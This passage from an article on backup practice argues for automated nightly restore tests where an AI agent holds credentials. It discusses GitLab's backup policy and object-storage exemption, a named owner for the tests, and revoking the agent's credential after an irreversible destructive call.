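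A quarter is too long to leave a broken backup undetected, so the small nightly test matters as well. Google recommends automating such tests, because people don't keep running them by hand, and sending an alert whenever a test doesn't report success. A nightly job should also compare production's retention settings and permissions with those of the tested copy, since a change made after the last test can invalidate its result.

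GitLab now backs up its databases every hour, sends an alert if a backup is missing and regularly tests restores. Its policy exempts object storage from automated restore tests because versioning and soft delete already protect the files. That exemption is a mistake for a system with an agent, because someone may have turned off versioning or soft delete, and a file can survive while the database loses its reference to it. Deleting and restoring one test file every night takes almost no resources.

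A very small business that can't run the full test every quarter should at least keep the nightly restore and try to delete a test item with each credential the agent can reach.

One named person should be responsible for the test and have the authority to act on a failure. If a destructive call turns out to be irreversible, the agent loses the credential that allowed it until the test passes. If the alerts or the restore fail, the purge job also stops, so that nothing becomes final while recovery is broken.
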